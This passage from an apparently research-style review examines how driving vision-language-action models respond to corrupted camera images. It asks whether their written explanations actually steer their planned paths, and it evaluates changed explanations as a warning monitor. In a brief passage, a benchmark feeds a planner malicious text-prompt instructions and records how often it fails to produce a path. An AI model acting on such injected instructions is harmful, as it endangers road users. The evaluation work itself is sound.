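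The published errors confirm that the deviation can't be an average per waypoint. The mean deviation across both groups, weighted by their size, is about 10.2 metres. At any waypoint, the distance between the clean and perturbed paths is at most the sum of their distances from the human driver's path. Those distances averaged 2.00 metres for the clean paths and 2.10 metres for the perturbed ones, so the average gap between the paths can't exceed 4.1 metres. Dividing 10.2 by eight gives about 1.3 metres, which is within that limit.

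A "5-metre" deviation is therefore about 0.6 metres per waypoint. Driving the same line 0.6 km/h faster would produce it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe deviations above 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, which doesn't follow from their definition. The 21.82-metre figure, about 2.7 metres per waypoint, could mean leaving the lane if the difference is sideways, or it could mean driving 2.6 km/h faster or slower. The study doesn't separate sideways differences from differences in speed.

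A large deviation also doesn't mean a worse path. If the clips with changed explanations accounted for the whole rise in error under the heaviest noise, their error would have risen by only about 0.57 metres on average. The equivalent figure for the dark condition is 0.13 metres. Two paths that are each 2 metres from the human driver's path, in unrelated directions, would typically be about 2.8 metres apart. That is close to the gap seen when explanations changed, so many of the new paths may have been alternatives of similar quality. The study compares the two groups' deviations but not their errors, which would show whether the new paths were worse.

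### Chance as a cause of changed explanations

Alpamayo R1 generates text partly at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed to the same value before every run, so repeating a run with the same image should give the same text. They argue that random sampling therefore doesn't contribute to the changes they measured.

Even when the random seed is fixed, a change in the output doesn't show that the model detected the road less accurately. Suppose the model gives the word "keep" a probability of 60% with a clean image and picks it whenever the random number is below 0.60. The random number is 0.59, so the model picks "keep". If faint noise in the image lowers the probability to 58%, the same random number makes the model pick another word, and the rest of the sentence changes with it.

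No control run used clean images and a different seed. If half of the explanations changed in such a run, the 52.7% that changed under the heaviest noise would be unremarkable. Under the mildest noise, 18.1% of explanations changed with no measurable loss of accuracy, which suggests that some would change even on clean images.

The paper also doesn't rule out that the link between explanation and path may be partly an artefact of the random seed. The model generates its path from random noise after writing the explanation. If both steps draw on the same stream of random numbers, changing the length of the explanation changes the noise the path starts from. The path would then change even if the words had no influence on it.

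An experiment with image filters also hints that some of the deviation is due to chance. None of six standard filters significantly reduced the deviation overall, but they cut it by 9.8 metres in clips where it had been above 30 metres and raised it by 7.9 metres where it had been below 10. A filter with no useful effect could produce this pattern, because extreme values tend to be less extreme on a second run. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest instead that filtering harms mildly degraded images.

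Chance is unlikely to account for all the changes. More noise changed more explanations, and 98.9% of all changed explanations had a different action word or referred to a different object. In one example under heavy noise, the model went from keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead to continuing on the grounds that nothing needed attention, which would be a dangerous mistake in a moving car.

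### Changed explanations as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested changed explanations as a warning signal. Their alarm went off when the explanation changed, and they counted a path as unsafe if it deviated by more than 5 metres. Over all eight perturbations, the alarm caught 64.7% of the unsafe paths and went off for 10.2% of the others. It was least reliable under the heaviest noise, where it caught 63.3% of unsafe paths and gave false alarms for 27.1% of the others, compared with 78.7% and 4.1% under the mildest noise.

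These rates measure how well a change in the text predicts a change in the path. Because the threshold is so low, they don't show how many dangerous paths the alarm would catch. A car in fog also has no clean image of the scene for comparison, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't claim to have a deployable monitor. They propose comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a classifier to use the text to predict large deviations in the path.

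*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the planned path fits the manoeuvre in the model's explanation. This is more practical because it needs no clean image. It would still miss the error in the example above if the path matched the mistaken explanation, because a model that fails to detect the vehicle ahead can still describe its plan accurately.

### Switching the explanations off

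Priyadershi and Frtunikj also limited the model to one token of text, which left no room for an explanation, and compared the results with those at the usual limit of 512. Averaged over clean images and all eight perturbations, the error was 2.33 metres without explanations and 2.06 metres with them, which they report as an 11.8% improvement.

Writing an explanation first reduced the model's planning error by 0.30 metres on clean images, 0.30 metres under the heaviest noise, and 0.20 metres in light fog. This is decent evidence that the model plans better when it explains first, although the effect is small relative to the differences between clips. It is little evidence that explanations protect against corruption, because the reduction was no larger in either corrupted condition than on clean images.

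The paper reports that error grew 15% more slowly with noise when explanations were on (0.0039 metres per unit of σ, against 0.0046 with them off). But in the main run, which also used explanations, error grew by 0.0048 metres per unit, faster than without them. Cutting the text off after one token may also put the model in a situation unlike its training, which would exaggerate the benefit of explanations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they changed the length limit rather than the reasoning alone.

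### How the car's recent motion hides visual loss

*Lost in Fog* includes no run without images, so its results can't be used to calculate how much of the model's accuracy depends on them. The straight-line prediction can't replace that run because, even without images, the model would still receive the car's recent motion, which shows whether the car is already braking or turning.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested VAD, an earlier planner without a language model, on nuScenes drives. VAD received camera images along with the car's speed and other motion data, which researchers call ego status. When the researchers replaced the images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect objects, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they instead halved the speed reading and left the images unchanged,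 the error rose to 3.19 metres.

VAD's error was 0.45 metres with software fog and 0.46 metres with blank images, so the fog had removed nearly all of the small benefit that VAD got from its cameras.

Li and colleagues also trained a small network without camera input, which planned from the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a navigation command. Its error was 0.35 metres, slightly lower than VAD's. One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right.

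A planner that doesn't receive the motion data depends far more on its cameras. *Bridging Past and Future* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested the planner BridgeAD without ego status, and blank images raised its error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. An open-loop test can therefore reveal the loss of camera input if the planner can't compensate with motion data.

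Newer driving models have a similar dependence. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, removed one input at a time from Alpamayo 1.5 on 120 recorded clips. Removing the motion history shifted the plan along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. On a separate set of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about twelve. The cameras mattered relatively more for steering. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) likewise found that vision and motion history dominate the model's path, and it detected no influence from explanations the researchers inserted.

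Language models that answer driving questions also rely on the speed they are given. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), telling models the car's correct speed improved every model's answers about the car's speed. Telling them a wrong speed pushed their scores below random guessing, so the models weren't using the images to check the speed they were given.

Motion data is a fair input because a real car knows its speed in fog. In these tests, however, the data comes from a human driving in clear weather. If a pedestrian stepped into the road during the recorded drive, the driver saw the pedestrian and began to brake. The researcher then adds fog to the images, but the motion history still contains the braking, so the model can continue to slow down without detecting the pedestrian. In real fog, the motion history would include that braking only if the model had already noticed the pedestrian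 itself.

### RoboDriveVLM and the case for language models

In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) claim that planners built on language models withstand sensor corruption better than conventional ones. They tested seven systems on nuScenes drives with six sensor corruptions (darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur), each at three severities. They degraded the lidar data as well as the images, except in darkness, which doesn't affect lidar.

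The table covers six of the systems and averages the published results over the six corruptions. UniAD and VAD are the conventional planners. For DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, the table uses versions that Liao and colleagues rebuilt from the original papers.

| System | Path error, clean → corrupted | Collision rate, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 → 0.94 m | 0.13% → 0.65% |
| VAD | 0.72 → 0.86 m | 0.22% → 0.52% |
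| DriveVLM | 0.69 → 0.81 m | 0.29% → 0.45% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 → 1.09 m | 0.58% → 0.56% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 → 0.56 m | 0.18% → 0.25% |
| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | 0.39 → 0.44 m | 0.14% → 0.18% |

The claim has some support, since UniAD's collision rate rose about fivefold and the language-based systems' rates rose much less. But in darkness, brightness and fog, VAD lost proportionally less accuracy than DriveVLM and OpenEMMA and had fewer collisions than either. VAD's average error rose by 19%, compared with about 31% for the camera-only RoboDriveVLM.

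Liao and colleagues rely heavily on the ratio of corrupted to clean collision rates, which makes UniAD look worst because its clean rate was the lowest. Under motion blur, UniAD's ratio was 908%, which sounds more alarming than the actual rise from 0.13% to 1.18%. OpenEMMA has a low ratio because its clean rate was more than four times UniAD's.

More importantly, the systems receive different information about the car's motion. DriveVLM gets the past two seconds of the car's path, and OpenEMMA gets five seconds of speed and curvature. The clean errors of UniAD and VAD match those of versions Li and colleagues tested in which the planning module doesn't receive ego status directly. When VAD's planner did receive it, the clean error was 0.37 metres, about half the 0.72 metres in this comparison. So the comparison can't separate the effect of a language model from that of a good motion history.

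OpenEMMA's results especially suggest weak dependence on images. Its error rose to between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six corruptions, although snow and motion blur alter an image in very different ways. A run with blank images would show whether the cameras contributed much more than that small increase in error suggests.

Adding lidar and radar helped RoboDriveVLM considerably, cutting its error in fog from 0.62 metres with cameras alone to 0.41. This is better evidence for extra sensors than the small gain Yan and colleagues saw when a VLM read radar maps as pictures, because Liao and colleagues trained RoboDriveVLM on such maps. However, Liao and colleagues don't appear to have degraded the radar data.

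The benchmark also has five corruptions of the text prompt: garbled characters, missing words, a driver's spoken commands, distracting conversation and malicious instructions. Some increased error far more than bad weather did. Garbled characters raised DriveVLM's error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres, and missing words raised RoboDriveVLM's from 0.39 to 1.35 metres.

When given malicious instructions, RoboDriveVLM failed to produce a valid path in 2,916 of 5,689 cases, yet its average error was still 0.40 metres. The usual measures leave out cases with no valid path, so a model can fail half the time without worsening its score. Liao and colleagues add a penalty for these failures, but it can at most double the error, so a model that produced one perfect path and failed on everything else would still score well.

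### When measured collisions fall in fog

Several of these planners appear to collide less when the images are worse. OpenEMMA's collision rate was lower under five of the six corruptions. In Li and colleagues' test, VAD's collision rate fell from 0.33% to 0.30% in fog and 0.26% in glare, though it rose to 0.54% with blank images.

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report the largest drops. They trained SparseDrive, a planner without a language model, only on drives in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The results below are for scenes where the car had to interact closely with other road users.

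| Images | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 m | 1.15% |
| Noise | 0.98 m | 1.09% |
| Fog | 0.86 m | 0.51% |
| Snow | 0.93 m | 1.40% |
| Brightness | 0.81 m | 0.19% |

In an open-loop test, a "collision" is an overlap between the planned path and the recorded position of another road user. If corruption makes the model plan a slightly slower or faster path, the simulated car may pass through a spot just before or after someone else occupied it. The five-in-six drop in collisions with brightened images therefore does not show that brightening prevents crashes.

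The overlap counts are probably tiny too. These scenes make up less than 5% of the Singapore test data. If they come from the usual nuScenes validation set, they contain at most 300 of its about 6,000 annotated moments, and a rate of 1.15% is at most three or four overlaps. A few lucky changes in timing could then produce the whole drop.

On larger samples, the collision rate can still reveal a few bad paths that the path error can easily hide by averaging over thousands of ordinary moments. In the same study, heavy software-generated snow barely changed the path error of the planner CoIRL-AD (from 0.63 to 0.64 metres), but its collision rate rose from 0.18% to 0.53%.

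Li and colleagues also measured how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road. With blank images, VAD's rate rose from 2.47% to 3.71%, which showed the problem more clearly than its path error did. But when they set the speed reading to zero, the rate fell to 1.23%, because a path that keeps the car stationary doesn't cross the road edge.

Most of the planners that Fang and colleagues tested have no language model. One exception, the VLA DriveVLA-W0, was tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rolls out the planned path and scores safety, progress and comfort. Under heavy noise, its score fell by one point, from 87.1 to 86.1, while the other six planners in that test lost between 3.3 and 13.5 points. This result fits the claim that language-based planners are more robust, but it comes from one model, and again there is no run without images.

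### What recorded drives leave out

Trajectory tests avoid the main weakness of question answering, which is the assumption that a model acts on what it can recognise. Cercola and colleagues show that this assumption is unsafe. They placed stationary obstacles in Alpamayo 1.5's lane in a simulator and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the images. The classifier distinguished obstacles from empty road almost perfectly. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model planned paths that ran into it. The model might well have answered correctly if asked whether there was an obstacle.

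It is risky to predict path error from accuracy on object questions, or the reverse. In Mammen and colleagues' test, software fog lowered Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on object questions by 2.6 points. In *Lost in Fog*, it raised Alpamayo R1's path error by 0.06 to 0.09 metres. Both effects are small, but the models and scenes differ, and points can't be converted into metres. Running both tests on the same model and clips would be a simple improvement.

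However, a recorded drive is a poor reference for driving in fog, because the human driver had a clear view and drove accordingly. If a model sensibly slowed down by 10% from 50 km/h, its path would fall behind the recorded one by an average of 4.5 metres over the 64 waypoints, fifteen times the error that the heaviest noise added in *Lost in Fog*. Alpamayo R1's average error rises by only 0.09 metres in heavy fog, so the model is probably driving much as it would on a clear day. It scores well for this even where 100 metres of visibility calls for a lower speed.

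Recorded drives can also make a remedy look better than it is. Fang and colleagues' main contribution is a method that adjusts a planner while it runs. The method changes about 0.01% of the parameters based on the counts in the paper, although the paper's text gives 0.11%. It pushes the model towards confident detections and compares the position the model predicted a moment earlier with the car's actual position. On nuScenes, it recovered an average of 57.6% of the path accuracy lost in fog and 26.0% of that lost in snow.

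In a recording, a human drove the car, so each comparison between the model's plan and the car's actual position gives the model a little information about good driving. If the model were driving, the car would mostly end up where the model had planned to go, even if the plan was bad, so the comparison would be much less informative. Some of the benefit may remain, since the method raised all five models' driving scores in a small simulator test.

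The most serious gap is in the situations that recordings contain. Cercola and colleagues searched real drives and found 273 moments when the car was moving and a stationary object lay ahead, but most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and the driver didn't need to brake. Alpamayo 1.5's planned paths overlapped the object in 2.5% of these samples, compared with 58.1% in the simulator with obstacles placed in the lane.

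The simulated images may have confused a model trained on real ones, and some of the obstacles were too close to avoid. But when the researchers gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and steered it towards braking, the overlap rate fell to 14.5%, so most of the overlaps were avoidable. None of the images had fog or noise. Human drivers rarely get into such situations, and corrupting recordings of their driving doesn't create them.

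## Tests of whether a driving model's stated reasoning steers the vehicle

Many driving VLAs, including Alpamayo R1, write a short explanation before they plan a path. If the path depends on that text, a model that misdescribes a foggy scene will probably also drive badly in it, so its answers about corrupted images are useful evidence about its driving. If it doesn't, a wrong answer may do no harm, and the car may not act on a correct one.

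Agreement between a driving model's stated reasoning and its planned path doesn't show that the reasoning steers the vehicle. Suppose fog hides a cyclist. The model's internal representation of the image no longer contains the cyclist, so the explanation doesn't mention one and the path doesn't leave room for one. The text and path change together because they share a cause. To test whether the text influences the path, researchers have to change the text, keep the images and everything else the same, and check whether the path changes.

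### How text can reach the path

The architecture limits how much influence is possible. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models with three designs:

- AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with action tokens, each of which stands for a small movement. It predicts every action token from all the text before it.
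- Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 write a one-sentence explanation. Their action expert then generates the path from the language model's internal state, which reflects the images as well as the text.
- ORION passes the internal vector of a special planning token to a separate planner. The planner doesn't receive the written words themselves.

The researchers left out a fifth model, OmniDrive, because its planner doesn't receive the reasoning output. Even accurate reasoning text therefore can't affect how the car drives.

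A connection between the model's stated reasoning and the car's planned path allows the reasoning to influence the path but doesn't ensure that it does. If the car's recent motion already predicts the path well, training may do little to strengthen that connection.

### Training with and without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested what reasoning contributes by changing the training data. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. Each sample has camera images, a text description of the car's motion and navigation goal, a written explanation and the human driver's path. They then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this data with different parts left out. The table shows their results over three seconds of driving, with scores out of 100.

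| Training data | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| No past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
| No motion or navigation data | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

The model that received no images drove as well as the one that received every input. Song and colleagues propose that the path comes mainly from the motion and navigation data and that the reasoning is a by-product of training. They call this the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis".

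The results fit the hypothesis, but a model could easily do well on the test without using its reasoning. The test covers at most three seconds of driving, and motion data usually predicts the vehicle's path well over that time. GPT-4.1 also wrote the training explanations after seeing the driver's future path, so they justify a decision that was already known. A model can learn to write such justifications without learning to plan from them.

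Retraining also can't show whether the model with reasoning uses its text, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. So Song and colleagues also tested the finished model by replacing the decision in its explanation with an incompatible one from another scene. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. Manalu and colleagues write that the study doesn't edit a fixed model's reasoning, but the latest version of the study does. The small drop doesn't rule out that the text affects the path, because the swap left the rest of the explanation intact, including a correct description of the scene, and a path can change without changing its score.

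In the same experiment, replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene lowered the closed-loop score by only 0.11 points, while cropping the correct images and adding noise lowered it by 1.59. The model was making almost no use of the scene, so the noise probably lowered the score because it was unlike anything in training, not because it hid the road. In a corruption test, a drop in score under noise therefore doesn't prove that the model was using what the noise hid.

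The most striking evidence that a model's stated reasoning doesn't steer the car comes from Song and colleagues, who mirrored the car's past path from left to right. In every sample they inspected, the model correctly explained from the images why the car should, for example, turn left, then planned a right turn to match the false history. Most of their models have only about 7 billion parameters, but GPT-4o, with no extra training, also described the scene correctly and followed false motion data.

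### Editing a model's own explanation

Manalu and colleagues measured changes in the path directly. They let each model write its explanation, edited the text, fed it back with the same images and compared the new path with the original. They either removed the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it (for example, turning "nudge left" into "nudge right"), negated it with a template, or swapped in a decision from another scene.

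Any rewording might move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of edit = path change after edit − path change after paraphrase

The researchers calculated path changes the way ADE is calculated, but between the model's own two paths, so the figures show how far the path moved, not whether it got worse. They also blanked the cameras for scale, and the table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking, calculated from the published distances.

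| Model and test set | Text removed | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

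AutoVLA, the model with the most direct link from text to path, reacted much more to missing text than to changed meaning. ORION showed broadly the same pattern, and rewriting its decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. The missing text was replaced with a row of full stops, which neither model normally sees before planning, so much of their reaction could be to unfamiliar input.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its stated reasoning. All three changes of decision moved its path, 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and path weak, which is fair relative to the cameras, but blanking every camera is an extreme comparison. The rewritten decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.1 metres at its end, which could put the car in the next lane if the shift is sideways.

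Removing Alpamayo 1.5's explanation had almost exactly the same effect as paraphrasing it. With clear images, the explanation therefore seems to add little to what the action expert already gets from other sources, although a false explanation can still divert the path. If this also holds in fog, a wrong explanation could do harm while a correct one would hardly help.

Alpamayo R1 has the same architecture as Alpamayo 1.5 but responded strongly only to the rewritten decision. According to Manalu and colleagues, the models differ only in Alpamayo 1.5's additional reinforcement learning. This suggests that training can strengthen the influence of text without a change in architecture, though the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

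The Alpamayo 1.5 result seems to contradict *CausalDriveBench*, which found that inserted explanations had no influence on the model's path, even though they called for incompatible behaviour. Masking some of the inputs made no difference. But that test used a single scene, while Manalu and colleagues used 349 recorded events. An average effect of half a metre is compatible with no effect in some scenes, so the larger experiment deserves much more weight.

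### Agreement without influence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited paths went in the direction, left or right, given in their explanations. AutoVLA's paths did in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

These results seem to be the reverse of those from the edits. AutoVLA's path nearly always agrees with its text but hardly changes when the text's meaning is changed. A shared cause would produce this pattern, and the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives is an obvious candidate. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without one affecting the other.

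Alpamayo 1.5's path changes with the meaning of its text but doesn't go in the stated direction. This could happen if the text mainly affects speed, since the distance measure doesn't separate speed from steering. The direction test may also underrate the Alpamayo models because it uses the side on which the path ends. A car that nudges right around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane by then, or the road may have curved left. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended 7 metres apart at the median, so many were probably real turns, which are easier to classify.

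In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that corruption moved Alpamayo R1's path 5.3 times as far when it also changed the model's explanation as when it didn't. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and that the text and path may depend on the same internal representations without one controlling the other.

Manalu and colleagues tested the same model, so we can roughly estimate how much the text contributed. In *Lost in Fog*, paths with changed explanations moved about 2 metres further per waypoint than paths with unchanged ones (after converting the published deviations). Rewriting the decision without changing the images moved the path 0.48 metres more than a paraphrase did. These figures suggest that the text accounts for about a quarter of the difference. Lost visual information, chance and the greater difficulty of some scenes could explain the rest. The estimate is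 rough because the clips and measures differ, but it shows that a strong correlation can coexist with a modest causal influence.

The path can also change when the text doesn't. Under the heaviest noise in *Lost in Fog*, paths with word-for-word identical explanations still moved by about a metre per waypoint. *What Do They See?* (2026) suggests how this might happen in Alpamayo 1. The study removed objects from the images and traced the effects through the model. Some removals had almost no effect at the token that passes information to the path generator but changed the path considerably, so visual information must have reached the generator some other way.

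Images influence a driving model's explanation of its action. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had cited as the reason for its action, the new explanation no longer cited it. But the new path didn't always match the new explanation. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation switched from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

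Language ability also seems to predict driving performance poorly. In *CausalDriveBench*, the correlation between path error and accuracy on questions about cause and effect was −0.1 across 13 models. UniDrive-VLA had the lowest path error (0.68 metres) but came seventh on the questions. Alpamayo 1.5 had the fourth-lowest path error but answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, though the scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong.

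Thirteen models are too few to rule out a real relationship, since a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. The comparison also doesn't test whether a given model drives worse in the conditions where its answers get worse, which is what matters most for corruption tests.

### When language training improves driving

The best case for question answering comes from *Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA* (2025). Wang, Duan and colleagues trained four general VLMs on questions about where objects are in traffic scenes and what would happen if the car took a certain action. The models then drove through 120 scenarios in a simulator, without having been trained to do so. Half the scenarios came from real drives, and in the other half a vehicle cut across the car's path.

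| Model | Question accuracy, before → after | Route completed | Scenarios driven off the road | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 53.9% → 79.2% | 61.5% → 66.7% | 58.3% → 44.2% | 36.7% → 30.0% |
| Llama3.2 | 50.0% → 75.7% | 52.9% → 63.2% | 65.8% → 55.8% | 48.3% → 26.7% |
| InternVL2-4B | 50.7% → 71.9% | 25.9% → 61.4% | 85.0% → 50.0% | 22.5% → 31.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 59.2% → 82.0% | 63.7% → 65.7% | 58.3% → 51.7% | 32.5% → 36.7% |

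All four models completed more of the route and left the road less often. Collisions fell for two models and rose for the other two. The rise for InternVL2-4B may not mean worse driving, because a trial ended when the car left the road, and a car that stays on the road longer has more time to hit something. Llama3.2's improvement is the most convincing, with collisions in 32 scenarios instead of 58. But the standard was low, since a car that always went straight completed 59.2% of the route.

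This is good evidence that learning to answer questions can improve driving, but the experiment's design favoured this result. Every half second, the model chose from a list of actions, and the simulator turned its choice into fixed steering and acceleration. This made driving a kind of multiple-choice question and guaranteed that the model's text controlled the car. Alpamayo's action expert is not forced to follow the text in this way. The images also had boxes and labels on the relevant objects, so the models had less to detect.

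Training a model on questions can improve its driving even if its answers never influence its actions. The training changes the model's weights, and if this improves its internal representation of the scene, both answers and actions can get better. That shared representation would be enough to make question scores informative about driving, provided that image corruption damages the part that both answers and actions use.

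Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, found that language training did not improve the driving of a model that already had extensive driving training. SimLingo learned from 3.1 million samples of simulated driving. Its driving score in closed-loop tests was 84.67 with no language training, 84.55 with training on driving commentary, and 84.41 with training on both commentary and questions. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The result plausibly differs from MetaVQA's because questions teach a general model things about traffic that a driving model has already learned from driving.

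Renz and colleagues also designed a training method, Action Dreaming, to connect a model's language to its actions. The usual training data pairs each image with one action, so the model can predict the action from the image and ignore any instruction. Action Dreaming simulates several possible futures from the same moment and pairs each with a different instruction, such as speeding up, changing lanes or driving towards a traffic cone. The image alone no longer determines the right path, so the model has to use the instruction.

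In a town kept out of the training data, SimLingo's planned path followed 73% of instructions, compared with about a quarter for a version trained only on the simulator's standard commands. Language can therefore steer a driving model when training makes the path depend on it. But following instructions from outside doesn't prove that the model follows its own commentary. SimLingo's driving score was 85.07 when it wrote commentary first and 84.41 when it didn't, a difference that was again within the margin of error.

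A driving model's average score can be similar with and without commentary even when the commentary greatly helps on some routes and hurts on others. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo repeatedly on the same benchmark with its commentary on and off. The commentary clearly improved driving on 14.5% of routes and worsened it on 23.6%, with no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small classifier to decide from the model's internal state when to write commentary, which raised the share of routes completed without an infraction from 67.3% to 76.2%. A gain of that size on the test routes makes it unlikely that the differences between routes were due to chance.

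Commentary affects SimLingo's driving, more often for the worse. But Ling and colleagues only switched the text on and off without changing its meaning, and AutoVLA shows that a model can react strongly to missing text even when the text's content has little effect. Editing SimLingo's commentary would be a better test of whether its content affects the driving.

Nearly all of these interventions used clear images, and the influence of text could well be different in fog. In the single scene from *CausalDriveBench*, the inserted explanations changed the path of another model, OpenREAD, only when the researchers masked its camera images. If other models behave the same way, they may rely on their text most when the images are poor, which is also when the text is most likely to be wrong. Repeating Manalu and colleagues' edits on foggy versions of the same clips would test this directly.

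## Closed-loop driving tests

In a closed-loop test, a steering mistake in fog changes the model's next input, so the test can show whether the model recovers from its own errors.

Suppose fog makes two models steer half a degree too far left. At 36 km/h, the car then drifts sideways by about 9 centimetres a second. If one model can still detect the lane markings and removes half of its offset each second, it stays within about 17 centimetres of its correct position, while a model that can't detect them is off by 1.7 metres after 20 seconds, about half the width of a lane. An open-loop test would give both models the same score, because every plan starts from the human driver's position, where there is no offset to correct.

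Speed errors can also grow. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light, waits through the red, falls behind schedule and eventually runs out of time. They call this the snowball effect and offer it as a plausible mechanism, but do not measure it.

The type of corruption probably matters too. Random noise that changes with every frame causes steering errors in both directions, some of which cancel out. Dirt on the lens hides the same part of the view until someone cleans it.

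### The driving score

The usual benchmark for these tests is Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Each route is built around one difficult situation, such as a car cutting in. The score for a route is

route score = route completion (%) × penalty₁ × penalty₂ × …

and the driving score is the average over all routes. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the route score by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and running a red light by 0.70. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without any infraction.

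A car that finishes the route but hits another car and runs a red light therefore scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that stops safely after 42% of the route also scores 42. In thick fog the safe stop is clearly better, but it earns no extra points, so a system that detects degraded input well and stops could score lower than one that keeps driving and happens to avoid infractions.

CARLA's own rules and Bench2Drive's rules score slow driving differently. CARLA's multiply the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Bench2Drive's move speed into a separate efficiency measure and allow more time. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under CARLA's rules and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's. A planner that sensibly slows down in fog could lose points under CARLA's rules.

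### Predicting closed-loop driving on clean images

If question scores don't predict driving even on clean images, a drop in those scores under corruption is hard to interpret. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested whether the scores predict driving with 15 open VLMs, which answered 14,000 questions and then drove through 100 scenarios in CARLA. Four times a second, each model received a front-camera image, an overhead view of the route, and text that included the car's speed and the coordinates of the route ahead. It replied with a steering value and a target speed.

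The table shows how well the models' ranking on each type of question matched their ranking as drivers. The intervals are approximate and were calculated for this report from the number of models.

| Type of question | Rank correlation with driving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (what is there, and how far away) | 0.66 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Context (combining cameras, moments and objects) | 0.60 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
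| Reasoning (what will happen next) | 0.42 | −0.1 to 0.8 |

With 15 models, a correlation of 0.42 isn't statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in eight. *DriveHierarchy* interprets the decline from 0.66 to 0.42 as a sign that perception limits driving more than reasoning does. That could be right, but the intervals overlap so much that the order may be due to chance.

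A bigger problem is that none of the models could drive competently. The best, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, scored 12.6 out of 100 on the benchmark's own version of the driving score, and nine of the 15 scored below 1.3. In the turning scenarios, every model averaged less than one point. The models ranked eighth to thirteenth scored between 0.7 and 1.1 in single runs, so a second run could easily reorder them. The correlations mostly reflect the difference between a few models that drive badly and many that hardly drive.

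In the benchmark's training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different groups of questions but not on driving. Its driving score rose from 0.9 to 4.9 with perception questions, 5.2 with context questions, 4.6 with prediction questions and 8.0 with all of them. This agrees with the MetaVQA result that learning to answer questions can improve driving.

Better perception can't explain all of the improvement in driving. Training on prediction questions made the model worse at most of the perception tasks, but its driving score still rose fivefold. Some of the improvement may come from replies that are easier for the software to parse. All the training questions require short answers in a fixed format, and the driving test also requires a fixed format. When the software can't parse a reply, the car repeats its last command.

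Wang and colleagues asked the corresponding question about planned paths, using published results for planners that other researchers had tested both ways. Across seven planners, the correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36. Planners with lower errors tended to drive better, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be chance (p = 0.43). UniAD had the lowest path error, 0.73 metres, and the second-lowest driving score. With only seven planners, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.79 to be significant, so the result doesn't rule out a relationship.

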